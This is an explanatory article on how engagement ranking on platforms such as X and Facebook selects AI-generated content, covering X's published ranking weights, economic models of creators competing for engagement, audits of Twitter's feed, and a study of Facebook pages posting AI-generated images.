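# How engagement ranking shapes the makers of AI-generated content

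## How ranking by engagement selects what gets made

Social networks, video sites and music services hold far more material than any one person could get through, so they use software called a recommender system to choose which posts, videos or songs each user sees and in what order. The system usually ranks items by predicting how the user will respond to them. These responses, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time, are together called engagement. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that recommender systems shape much of what Facebook and YouTube are like, and that TikTok, the short-video app, runs almost entirely on them.

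A producer is any person, company or automated system that publishes content for reach or money. Few people will see what a producer posts unless the ranking system shows it to them. Many platforms also pay producers by views, by engagement or with a share of advertising revenue, so the predictions used to order users' feeds also affect what producers earn.

Generative models are AI systems that turn written instructions into text, images, audio or video, and they have cut the cost of making a passable post to almost nothing. Critics call the bulk output "AI slop", though people disagree about what the term covers. Ranking influenced what people made long before these models existed, but the models let producers make many more attempts.

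### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, the social network that went by the name Twitter until July 2023, makes a convenient example because it has published its code. Its 2023 release was the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula, Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

In May, X (2026) published documentation of how its main feed, For You, selects posts. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which a similarity search of the whole platform matches to the user's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's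 history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways. These include liking it, replying to it, reposting it, lingering over it or following its author, as well as muting or blocking the author or reporting the post. The system combines these probabilities into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and shows the user the top of the list. The user's actions are then added to the history used for the next predictions.

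The combination is a weighted sum. For a user u and a post p,

score(u, p) = w₁ · P₁(u, p) + w₂ · P₂(u, p) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, p)

where Pᵢ(u, p) is the predicted probability of response i and wᵢ is a fixed weight for that response. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from its ranking system. Separate filters still remove content such as spam and gore, but no one at the company specifies what makes a post good. The model learns whatever patterns in past behaviour predict a response, and a producer who finds such a pattern gains reach whether or not anyone at X would approve of it.

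The weights came out with a larger release in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A blogger used AI to help read that code and, in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, listed weights of 0.5 for a predicted like, 5 for a predicted reply and −234 for a predicted report. The table applies those weights to two posts competing for the same viewer, using illustrative probabilities.

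| Response | Weight | Holiday photo: probability | Holiday photo: points | Provocative claim: probability | Provocative claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.038 | | 0.092 |

The provocative claim ranks well above the photo because people will argue with it, even though it is half as likely to get a like and ten times as likely to get a report. The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, not counts of what other viewers have done. The blogger explains that reports are so rare that a predicted report would have no noticeable effect without a very large weight. Many users mistakenly divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

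X then adjusts the summed score. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and so on down to a floor of 0.25, and it multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It can also lift one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth slot, which gives new posts a trial. These rules matter little to someone who publishes a few posts a week, but they give someone who publishes hundreds a day a reason to spread the posts over many small accounts and use the trial slot to test each one. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs the published code, and several Slashdot commenters immediately questioned whether it does.

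### Variation, success and copying

Selection pressure is the tendency of a ranking and payment system to make some kinds of content or producer multiply and others disappear. The idea comes from biology. A population changes by selection, without anyone planning it, if its members vary, some do better because of their differences, and newcomers copy the successful ones.

A content farm, an operation that publishes large volumes of cheap content to earn money from traffic or engagement, can meet all of these conditions with a text prompt. For example, an operator might ask a model for a short video in which a stray dog leads a firefighter to a trapped child, then make new variants in minutes by swapping the dog for a horse or the firefighter for a bus driver. If the ranking system gives one variant 400 views and another 900,000, the operator can turn the winner into a template, a prompt with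 fixed wording and a few blanks, and fill in the blanks hundreds of times. A rival who sees the video can describe it to another model and ask for something similar. Both kinds of copying preserve most of what made the video popular, even if neither operator knows which part that was.

Differences in success on real platforms are large. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) measured how much more or less visible the ranking made each tweet. Tweets that drew no likes lost about 88 per cent of their visibility. Over most of the range of engagement rates, tweets that drew retweets gained around 75 per cent, and those that drew quotes gained around 110 per cent. Part of the gap is circular, since a tweet that few people see has few chances to be liked. This makes little difference to the producer, because few people will see a post that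 starts badly either way.

Selection among producers differs from deliberate learning by one of them, though the two are easy to confuse. Selection works even if nobody learns anything. Thousands of people each stick with whatever format they started with. Those whose format pays keep posting, open more accounts and attract imitators, and the rest give up. A deliberate learner tries several formats, reads the view counts and moves effort toward whatever did best. The feed can end up looking the same, but the learner gets there faster and can adapt when the ranking changes, while a selected population shifts only as people quit and others join. Removing a clever operator ends that operator's learning but does little against selection, because plenty of others already use the format.

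Makers can now use AI to help them read the ranking rules. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick tells other users what had changed in X's code. Mick goes through each release with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the thread, the weight on a predicted like had risen to 0.708, and the weight on a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X had also created labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and a post with the reply label would get no points for predicted replies. Mick guessed that this penalty was live but could not confirm it, because one switch was missing from the public code. X was targeting engagement bait, meaning content designed to provoke a measurable response whatever its value to the viewer, and within about a day of the release its users had a list of what to post instead.

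### What a five-cent post changes

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real payment rates differ from one programme to the next. A post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000,000 views and otherwise gets 500. The platform pays $0.20 per 1,000 views. Expected views are

0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 500 ≈ 1,500

so expected income is about $0.30. Someone who spends $20 of time and materials on each post loses about $19.70 on average. Someone who spends $0.05 makes about $0.25. The audience, the ranking and the pay are identical in the two cases.

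Making more posts also removes most of the luck. With $1,000, a producer who spends $20 per post can make 50 posts and has roughly a 5 per cent chance of a hit, while one who spends $0.05 per post can make 20,000 and expect about 20 hits. Even a $0.05 post that fails makes a profit, since 500 views bring in $0.10.

Call this format A, and add a format B with twice the chance of a hit. B's expected income is about $0.50, so at a cost of $0.05 it nets $0.45 a post against $0.25 for A. The replicator rule, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory, converts payoffs into growth:

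next share = current share × net payoff ÷ mean net payoff

If each format starts with half of all posts, the mean net payoff is $0.35 and B's share grows to 0.5 × 0.45 ÷ 0.35, or about 64 per cent, after one round. It reaches about 76 per cent after the second round and passes 90 per cent after the fourth. This requires only that producers expand in proportion to what they earn, or that newcomers copy them in that proportion. Nobody has to compare A with B, and viewers' opinions of the formats affect the result only through the chance of a hit.

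A producer would need a great many posts to find out by experiment that B is better. After 1,000 posts of each, the expected result is one hit for A and two for B, which chance could easily reverse. After 20,000 of each, it is 20 and 40, which chance is unlikely to reverse. The larger test costs $2,000 at five cents a post and $800,000 at twenty dollars, so cheap generation lets small producers run experiments that only a large studio could have paid for.

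A very low cost per post lets weak formats survive for longer. At a cost of $0.25 a post, by contrast, A would net $0.05 and B $0.25, and B's share would jump from 50 to 83 per cent in one round. A very low cost also brings in far more producers and shortens each round from weeks of work to an afternoon.

The replicator rule as used here also unrealistically holds payoffs fixed. Viewers tire of a format, and X's code lowers the scores of posts that closely resemble one another, so a format's payoff should fall as it spreads. Formal models of creators competing for a limited audience account for this.

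### What Twitter's ranking amplified

How much this matters to viewers depends on how well engagement tracks what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of this question with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, shuffled together, and said which emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side.

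The chronological set is a good baseline because it already reflects whom people chose to follow. Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could simply mean people follow emotional accounts.

In the preprint of the same work, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of the ordinary spread among tweets. The tweets that the ranking picked expressed more anger (0.47), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). The political ones were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political out-group (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about that out-group (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). By the usual convention in social science, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so the difference in anger is close to medium and the rest are small. Labels from GPT-4 gave broadly the same picture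 as the readers' own judgements.

Participants reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness. The team had expected those last three emotions to fall, reasoning that platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen for them. Yet randomised experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so users' behaviour did not match what they said they wanted. In an exploratory test, the team also built a timeline for each person out of the tweets that person said they valued most. It held less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the reader's existing views, which would be a drawback of asking people directly. The participants were paid crowd workers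 who rated about twenty tweets a session, and X has since replaced the ranking model they were judging. The gap between behaviour and stated wishes seems more likely to last than the exact figures.

Engagement in such a system is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone actually wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People who gain from a high score find ways to raise it that do nothing for the original goal.

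In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed fitted their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Posts that the ranking was more likely to promote ran mildly against those values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

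People's own likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a user argues with a post, the model learns to predict that this user will reply to such posts, and the feed shows more of them. The idea is plausible, but the evidence on personal engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and the team says the mechanism still needs a causal test.

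Both audits examined which posts the ranking picked from the existing supply, but producers can change that supply. If a predicted reply carries ten times the weight of a predicted like, producers have a reason to make posts that start arguments, and at five cents a post, an operator can afford to make ten thousand versions of one.

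## Economic models of creators competing for engagement

Payoffs are fixed in the five-cent example, but in game theory each creator's payoff depends on what the others make. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no creator can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium shows where a given set of rules would push creators who care only about their payoff. Real creators may not reach it, and few of these models come with data.

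### Quality and gaming tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who can win engagement in two ways. They can improve a post, for example by checking its facts, which benefits the user. Or they can add gaming tricks, such as sensational or offensive wording, which raise engagement but leave the user worse off. Call the amount of quality x and the amount of tricks y. The simplest version of the model has three formulas:

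value to the user = b + x − y/t

engagement = x + y

cost to the creator = x + k·y

The constant b is what a user gets from a post that took no effort, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and k is the effort tricks take relative to quality. Since k is below 1, raising engagement takes less effort with tricks than with quality.

Each creator publishes one post without seeing the others. When a user arrives, the platform sets aside every post with a negative value to that user, who would ignore it anyway, and shows the remaining post with the highest engagement. The creator of that post earns 1. All the creators bear their costs whether they win or lose, so

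expected payoff = probability that the platform shows the post − cost

No single kind of post is stable, because if two rivals made identical posts, either could win every time by putting in slightly more effort. In equilibrium, creators therefore choose their effort at random, which can also be interpreted as many creators putting in different amounts of effort.

Suppose two creators compete, with b = 1, t = 1 and k = 0.1. A creator uses tricks first, because they cost a tenth as much as quality. Beyond y = 1, the user leaves unless the creator adds a unit of quality for each extra unit of tricks, so x = y − 1. In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues derive, the probability that a creator uses at most y tricks equals the cost of the post with y tricks. A post with y = 1.5 has quality 0.5 and costs 0.65, and it beats the rival's post 65 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff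 is zero. The same holds for every post up to y ≈ 1.82, where the cost reaches 1, so neither creator expects to gain from competing.

Posts with more tricks are also better made, because only a good post can use that many tricks without driving users away. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks. When tolerance differs among users, it holds only among posts aimed at users with the same tolerance.

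One test of whether tricks and quality rise together used tweets from Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users. It used readers' ratings of how angry each author seemed as a proxy for tricks, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones, but practically zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feeds. The signs mostly fit the theory, but the test is weak. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may show only that anger attracts likes.

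The table works out the same two-creator example for different costs of tricks and different ways of ranking.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of tricks (k) | Average quality consumed | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

In the model, the average quality of what users consume falls when tricks become harder to pull off. A creator will never put in more effort than winning is worth, and competing for the top spot takes both tricks and quality, so when tricks take more effort, less is left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could improve the quality of what people see by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would not have to work to guess it and tricks would become easier. They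 cite Twitter's 2023 release as a step in the right direction.

As k rises from 0.1 to 0.5, quality falls by almost three quarters, but the user ends up slightly better off (last column of the table) because creators also cut back on tricks. The argument for publishing the formula therefore depends on counting the quality of posts and ignoring the tricks that come with it.

Engagement ranking also serves these users much worse than random recommendation. If the platform recommends at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they all publish plain posts and the user gets b = 1. If it ranks by engagement, creators add tricks until the user is barely willing to stay. This result requires that users have the same tolerance and that b is positive. When b is zero or negative, users get nothing under either method. In a version based on watch time with two levels of tolerance, engagement ranking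 can be better for users than random recommendation if the levels are close together, and can be worse if they are far apart.

Variety among users lowers quality in another way. If there are N widely spaced levels of tolerance, a creator can realistically target only one of them and win about 1/N of the audience, so only an investment of about 1/N in quality is worth making. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with two thirds if the platform ranked by quality. With enough levels, engagement ranking can even produce less total engagement than quality ranking, which matters even to a platform that cares only about advertising. No platform can observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional user feedback might be a good enough substitute.

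This model does not include AI, but a generator could be represented in it as a reduction in creators' costs. If AI halved the cost of both quality and tricks in the example with k = 0.1, average quality consumed would more than double, from 0.52 to 1.12. The value to the user would stay close to zero, because creators would spend the savings on both more tricks and the quality needed to make up for them.

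### Free output that does not match tastes

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where everyone has free access to the same AI generator and the platform cannot tell its output from human work. Posts differ in kind but not in quality. The paper's example is pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, which can vary in breed, posture, background and style.

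Three sets of shares describe the market:

- p is the share of viewers who prefer each kind. Creators' own tastes follow the same shares.
- g is the share of each kind in the generator's output.
- q is the share of each kind among the posts that end up on the platform.

A creator can make a post of the kind they like by hand, at cost c, or take a free post from the generator, with its kind drawn at random from g. Creators may also make nothing, but none do, because a free post always earns something.

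Viewers look only at posts of the kind they prefer. The number of likes in each kind is p^α · q^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Economists use formulas of this type to describe how two groups find each other, such as workers and jobs. Doubling the posts of one kind less than doubles the likes, because viewers have limited time. Dividing by q gives the likes per post. If each like brings in one unit of money and the platform keeps a share γ of it, a creator earns

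revenue per post = (1 − γ)(p/q)^α

A post earns more when its kind is scarce relative to the number of people who want it. Total engagement across all kinds reaches its maximum of 1 when supply matches tastes (q = p).

Because the generator is free, supply cannot match tastes unless the generator reproduces them exactly. If supply did match tastes, every post would earn 1 − γ, whatever its kind. A creator working by hand would keep 1 − γ − c, while one using the generator would keep 1 − γ. Creators would switch to the generator, and the mix of posts would move away from p and towards g. Chaimanowong argues that a generator trained on finite data never reproduces tastes exactly. For some creators to keep working by hand, their kind of post must stay scarce enough to earn them an extra c.

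A small example shows the size of the effect. Half of viewers prefer a common kind of picture and half prefer a scarce kind, so p = (0.5, 0.5). The generator produces the common kind 80 per cent of the time, so g = (0.8, 0.2), and α = 0.5. If everyone uses the generator, q = g and total engagement is

√(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63 + 0.32 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent of the maximum. A common post earns √(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.79 times (1 − γ), and a scarce one earns √(0.5/0.2) ≈ 1.58 times (1 − γ). A creator who uses the generator gets the average of these, weighted 80 to 20, which is about 0.95(1 − γ). Making the scarce kind by hand pays only if

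1.58(1 − γ) − c > 0.95(1 − γ)

which means that c must be below about 0.63(1 − γ). Nobody makes the common kind by hand, since it earns less than the average free post even before the cost.

When c is below the cut-off, some creators who like the scarce kind of content return to making it by hand. Each creator who returns makes that kind less scarce, and they stop returning once handwork and free output give them the same payoff.

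| Cost of a hand-made post, c | Scarce-kind creators working by hand | Scarce kind's share of posts | Engagement relative to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63(1 − γ) or more | 0% | 20% | 0.949 |
| 0.5(1 − γ) | 11% | 24% | 0.963 |
| 0.3(1 − γ) | 32% | 33% | 0.984 |
| 0.1(1 − γ) | 60% | 44% | 0.998 |

Even in the worst row, engagement is only 5 per cent lower. The loss falls on viewers who prefer the scarce kind of post, because they make up half the audience but only a fifth of the posts suit them.

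### Paying for scarce content

Chaimanowong's remedy is to pay a bonus w for any post that earns at least some threshold v, which requires no AI detector. In the example where everyone uses the generator, only posts of the scarce kind reach a threshold set between 0.79(1 − γ) and 1.58(1 − γ). Generated posts of that kind get the bonus too, but a creator who makes the scarce kind by hand earns it every time, while one who uses the generator earns it one time in five. The bonus therefore adds 0.8w more, on average, to the earnings of the creator who works by hand.

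The platform has to decide whether the bonus is worth paying. In one of Chaimanowong's numerical cases, with the same g as the example above, c and 1 − γ are both 0.15. Handwork then costs more than the cut-off of about 0.095, so without a bonus everyone uses the generator. To bring back the first hand-made post, the bonus must cover the 0.055 difference, which takes w ≈ 0.055 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.07. Raising the scarce kind from 20 to 28 per cent of posts would take a bonus of about 0.11, which would cost the platform 0.031 per viewer and bring in 0.022. Chaimanowong concludes that the platform should pay no bonus in this case and let everyone use the generator. If only 10 or 15 per cent of the generator's output were the scarce kind, the platform would do best with a bonus of a little over 0.09.

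Simulations with a small diffusion model, a real image-style generator, gave similar results. The model was trained on too little data and served unusual tastes badly. With no bonus, the platform's profit was 0.781 per viewer. A bonus with a fairly high threshold raised it to 0.806, while a lower threshold brought in more revenue but cut profit to 0.789. Chaimanowong then let a better-trained model retrain for ten rounds on whatever the platform held. Viewers' tastes clustered around two points, but without a bonus the posts drifted into the gap between them, where there were few viewers. The best bonus raised total profit over the ten rounds by about 8 per cent.

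These figures assume that the platform keeps 85 or 90 per cent of revenue, whereas Chaimanowong gives 30 to 45 per cent as typical of YouTube and Meta. If the platform keeps 45 per cent and c again equals 1 − γ, the same formulas make any bonus a loss, even when only a tenth of the generator's output is the scarce kind. This is because the platform gains less from each extra like and handwork costs more to subsidise. The proof that no other payment rule does better than a threshold also requires γ to be at most 2α/(1 + α), which is two thirds when α = 0.5, so it does not cover the numerical examples.

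### When human and AI producers coexist

In Chaimanowong's model, human work survives in the gaps that the generator leaves. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) reach a related answer with a different model in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. Creators compete for a topic's traffic, and each gets a share in proportion to the amount and quality of their content. Any creator can switch to AI at no cost. What the AI can produce depends on how much human content it has to learn from, and is given by a·S^r, where S is the total human content, a is how efficiently the AI uses it, and r is between 0 and 1.

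Yao and colleagues show that, for a single topic and under a mild condition, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient ones keep working by hand. The share using AI grows with the AI's ability and the number of creators, and shrinks as traffic grows. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost everyone uses AI.

In one set of simulations, a more capable AI reduced the total output and earnings of human creators but raised the average for those who remained, sometimes above what AI users earned. In another set, the AI was an outside competitor and human creators chose how to divide their effort among five topics of very different popularity. Once the AI was strong enough, they moved from the popular topics to the niche ones.

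Coexistence is partly built into this model. If every human left, S would be zero and the AI would produce nothing, so somebody would always have a reason to come back. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a generator that has already learned from decades of human work. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models the competition over time, and in its model human creation on each topic eventually stops. Human creators can at best postpone that moment and earn as much as possible first.

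The competition may also never settle. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators and several topics that has no equilibrium. Creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds to the tougher competition by doing less. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to making content by hand. Next, B switches to AI, A changes course again, B gives up AI, and the cycle restarts.

Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, find similar instability when one creator's effort improves other creators' AI-assisted work. Neither giving all attention to the best post nor dividing it in proportion to quality guarantees an equilibrium. They propose fixing each creator's maximum share of attention in advance and scaling it by the quality of that creator's own work, so that nobody's reward depends on beating a rival. This always produces an equilibrium, but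 finding the best shares is computationally hard, and the platform must know in advance who benefits from whose work.

Evidence from Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, partly supports this picture. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied established artists who did not take up AI as a main tool after a prominent image generator launched. Illustrators uploaded significantly less, while comic artists, who need a consistent style from one panel to the next, were less affected. The fall was larger among illustrators who drew characters from the franchises that AI images had flooded most heavily, such as Pokémon. These more exposed illustrators also avoided the tags that AI posts favoured and drew from a wider range of franchises. That fits the prediction that humans move away from the areas where AI is strongest, though the drop in uploads means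 that many did not simply move.

### Assumptions that real platforms break

In Immorlica and colleagues' model, the link between quality and tricks depends on users being able to judge a post before they consume it, but real clickbait works because they can't. If users could judge a post only afterwards, creators would have no need to offset tricks with quality, and tricks alone would be the easiest way to reach the top of the ranking. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest that, for clickbait, the model could describe users who leave the platform altogether when its content makes them worse off. Such departures would hurt the platform as a whole much more than the creator who caused them.

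The platform in their model also knows in advance how every user will respond to every post. A real platform has to find out by showing new posts to people. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a common method in which a new video is shown to about 100 viewers, then to 500 if it does well, and then to 2,500. Viewers give these trials limited time, so when uploads multiply, each video gets fewer trial viewers and its results depend more on chance.

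The share of good videos among uploads also affects how many of the videos that pass a trial are good. Suppose that 90 per cent of good videos and 10 per cent of mediocre ones pass. If 5 per cent of uploads are good, about a third of those that pass are good. If 0.05 per cent are good, fewer than one in 200 of those that pass are. Zou and Xu's simulation starts with 5 per cent good videos and keeps the number of good ones constant as uploads grow. The top tier is still almost entirely good when uploads have tripled, but only about 12 per cent good when they have grown tenfold. If the added videos are just good enough on the trial measures to pass, the share falls to about 7 per cent when uploads have only tripled.

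The parameters are illustrative. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled each one, good videos fell below half of the top tier at anywhere from about three to forty times the original volume. But as long as trials use up attention, it is hard to keep the share of good videos from falling as volume grows. Some of this sorting used to happen without using attention, because the effort of making a video kept most people from trying.

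Neither main model accounts for volume, since each creator makes at most one post. Unlike Chaimanowong's creators, an operator with thousands of posts can learn from view counts which kinds are scarce and then prompt for them. If everyone could do that without effort, generated posts would make supply match tastes without human work, and the bonus would have no purpose. Chaimanowong replies that the kinds in the model are the variations left over after a prompt, and that refining the output further takes effort. That is true of one artist making one picture, but it is less convincing for a content farm, which can spread the effort of finding a good prompt over everything it makes with it.

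A revenue threshold also does not separate scarce content from clickbait. In Chaimanowong's model, a post earns a lot only because too few others serve its audience. Once creators can use tricks like those Immorlica and colleagues describe, some of the highest-earning posts will be ones that manipulated people into responding, and they will receive the bonus too.

Neither model includes AI detection or creators who hide their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) includes both. Its creators decide whether to use AI and whether to disclose it, knowing that viewers value AI-labelled content less, that the platform's detector makes mistakes, and that the platform punishes those it catches. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings from AI are substantial but not overwhelming. As AI improves,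 the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to no enforcement. Creators as a group earn less under required disclosure, even when it benefits the platform.

Platforms already fall somewhere in the middle of that range. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed their stated policies and found 13 that say they automatically label AI-made content when users do not, or even when users are not required to. Only a few do more than add a label when someone breaks the disclosure rules. Chaimanowong's assumption of no detection is therefore too pessimistic for now, but a label affects a producer's income only if viewers or the ranking system respond to it.

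In both models, the platform sets its rules once and creators then adjust. An equilibrium for one set of weights is a poor guide to a platform such as X, which changed its weights within a few months, particularly if creators can adapt faster than the platform can revise them.

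## Facebook pages that post AI-generated images

Facebook is one of the best-documented places where producers fitted generated content to a ranking system. In March 2024, pictures of Jesus fused with shrimps spread across Facebook, then became a joke on other networks as "Shrimp Jesus". Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook* also lists versions of Jesus made of crab, watermelon, spaghetti and Fanta. The shrimp pictures came from a Facebook page, a type of public profile that shops, bands and clubs use to post to followers. The page had earlier shared clickbait links to a content farm.

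*How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), the founding study of such pages, examined 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Its evidence comes mostly from 2023 and early 2024, before Facebook began routinely labelling AI images and when it recommended far fewer posts from strangers than it does now. The study therefore shows how the practice started, and later work is needed to show how it has changed since.

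### How the study found its pages

DiResta and Goldstein noticed identical captions on pages with no visible connection. They searched for those phrases in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers search public Facebook posts, and each phrase led to more pages. They then looked at pages that shared one another's posts, ran Facebook groups together or appeared in Facebook's suggestions next to a page they had already found. They also got leads from users who hunt for AI images as a hobby and from what Facebook recommended to them.

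The researchers judged by eye whether images were AI-generated. One page of statues had a figure with three hands and another whose hands melted together. They also looked for batches of similar images. A page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of artfully arranged sushi, all in the recognisable style of a generator such as Midjourney. A single suspicious picture was not enough to include a page.

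This method finds careless operators but misses those who checked images for malformed hands, mixed in real photographs or used AI only occasionally. Nearly all the captions were in English. The sample probably also overrepresents successful pages, because operators are less likely to copy captions that got little response, and hobbyists are less likely to notice pages that few people saw. The study can show that AI images sometimes did extremely well, but not how often.

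In April 2024, the pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681. Of the subjects DiResta and Goldstein counted, houses and cabins were the most common (43 pages), followed by children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). A crab version of Jesus drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments, and four other examples drew between 805,000 and 1.4 million reactions each.

Researchers could see reactions, comments and shares, but not views, except for the 20 most viewed posts that Meta publishes each quarter. One of those posts in the third quarter of 2023 was an apparently AI-generated image of a kitchen from a former cooking page. It had 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, or about one interaction for every 21 views. The Stanford summary of the preprint gave the images' total as hundreds of millions of engagements, while the published article gives it as hundreds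 of millions of exposures, a much smaller claim because posts can get far more views than interactions.

### How operators earned from reach

DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages into three classes.

| Class | What put a page in it | How it used its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers | Frequent low-effort posts, plus either clickbait leading to an outside website or a suspicious growth in followers | Sent people to websites full of advertising |
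| Scammers | A stolen, bought or traded page, a false identity, or fake products | Offered goods that did not exist, or asked for personal details |
| Other creators | Frequent AI images without disclosure, but no clear evidence of manipulation | Built a following, often for no obvious purpose |

Some spam pages posted images of tiny homes and directed readers to a site that supposedly explained how to build one. Others used images of celebrities, babies or animals to lead people to content farms, some of which seemed to consist mostly of AI-written text. Scam pages implied that they sold the furniture or houses in their pictures. Accounts that looked fake, with new profiles and stolen, mirrored photos, then approached people who had left admiring comments.

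Many pages belonged to clusters of pages that appeared to share an operator. Six pages with more than 400,000 followers in total described themselves as part of the "Pil&Pet Corporation". They posted AI images with similar captions and had operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States.

The creators with no visible business are harder to explain. In Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why*, Goldstein said some might be building an audience to exploit later, but most had probably just found a tactic that worked. 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* describes pages that at first seemed only to be gathering followers and later began sending them to ad-filled sites or scams, so a page's class could change. DiResta and Goldstein did not interview any operators, and their classes omit another possible source of income, Facebook's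 bonus payments to page owners.

### From links to pictures

Some spam pages were older than the image generators and changed their methods over time. A page called "Love God &God Love You" had mostly posted links to outside websites before it began posting large numbers of photos. Spam pages also moved the link from the post to the first comment. The picture could then collect reactions in the feed while the link in the comment sent people to the website.

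Some operators also used existing pages instead of building an audience from scratch. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, often after covering an entirely different subject. "Life Nature" had been the page of a touring band since 2011, with about 9,400 followers. It changed its name on 29 December 2023 and gained 328,900 followers between 31 December and 6 January. Its second post under the new name drew more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments. The band's booking agent said that someone had hacked the page. Other pages had once belonged to a church, a windmill seller and a high school band. Follower counts on some of these pages jumped before the pages had posted anything that could explain the increase, which suggests that the operators used fake accounts to make the pages look established.

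The page operators used captions to ask for sympathy or praise. "No one ever blessed me" appeared under pictures of old people, amputees and infants, and "Made it with my own hands" under pictures of people posing beside carvings. Posts with the caption "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" collected more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024.

The crab Jesus image also carried the caption "Made it with my own hands!", which makes no sense under that picture. Operators most likely copied captions that had done well elsewhere without asking why they worked, and such copying is enough for selection to occur.

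### Why the pictures spread

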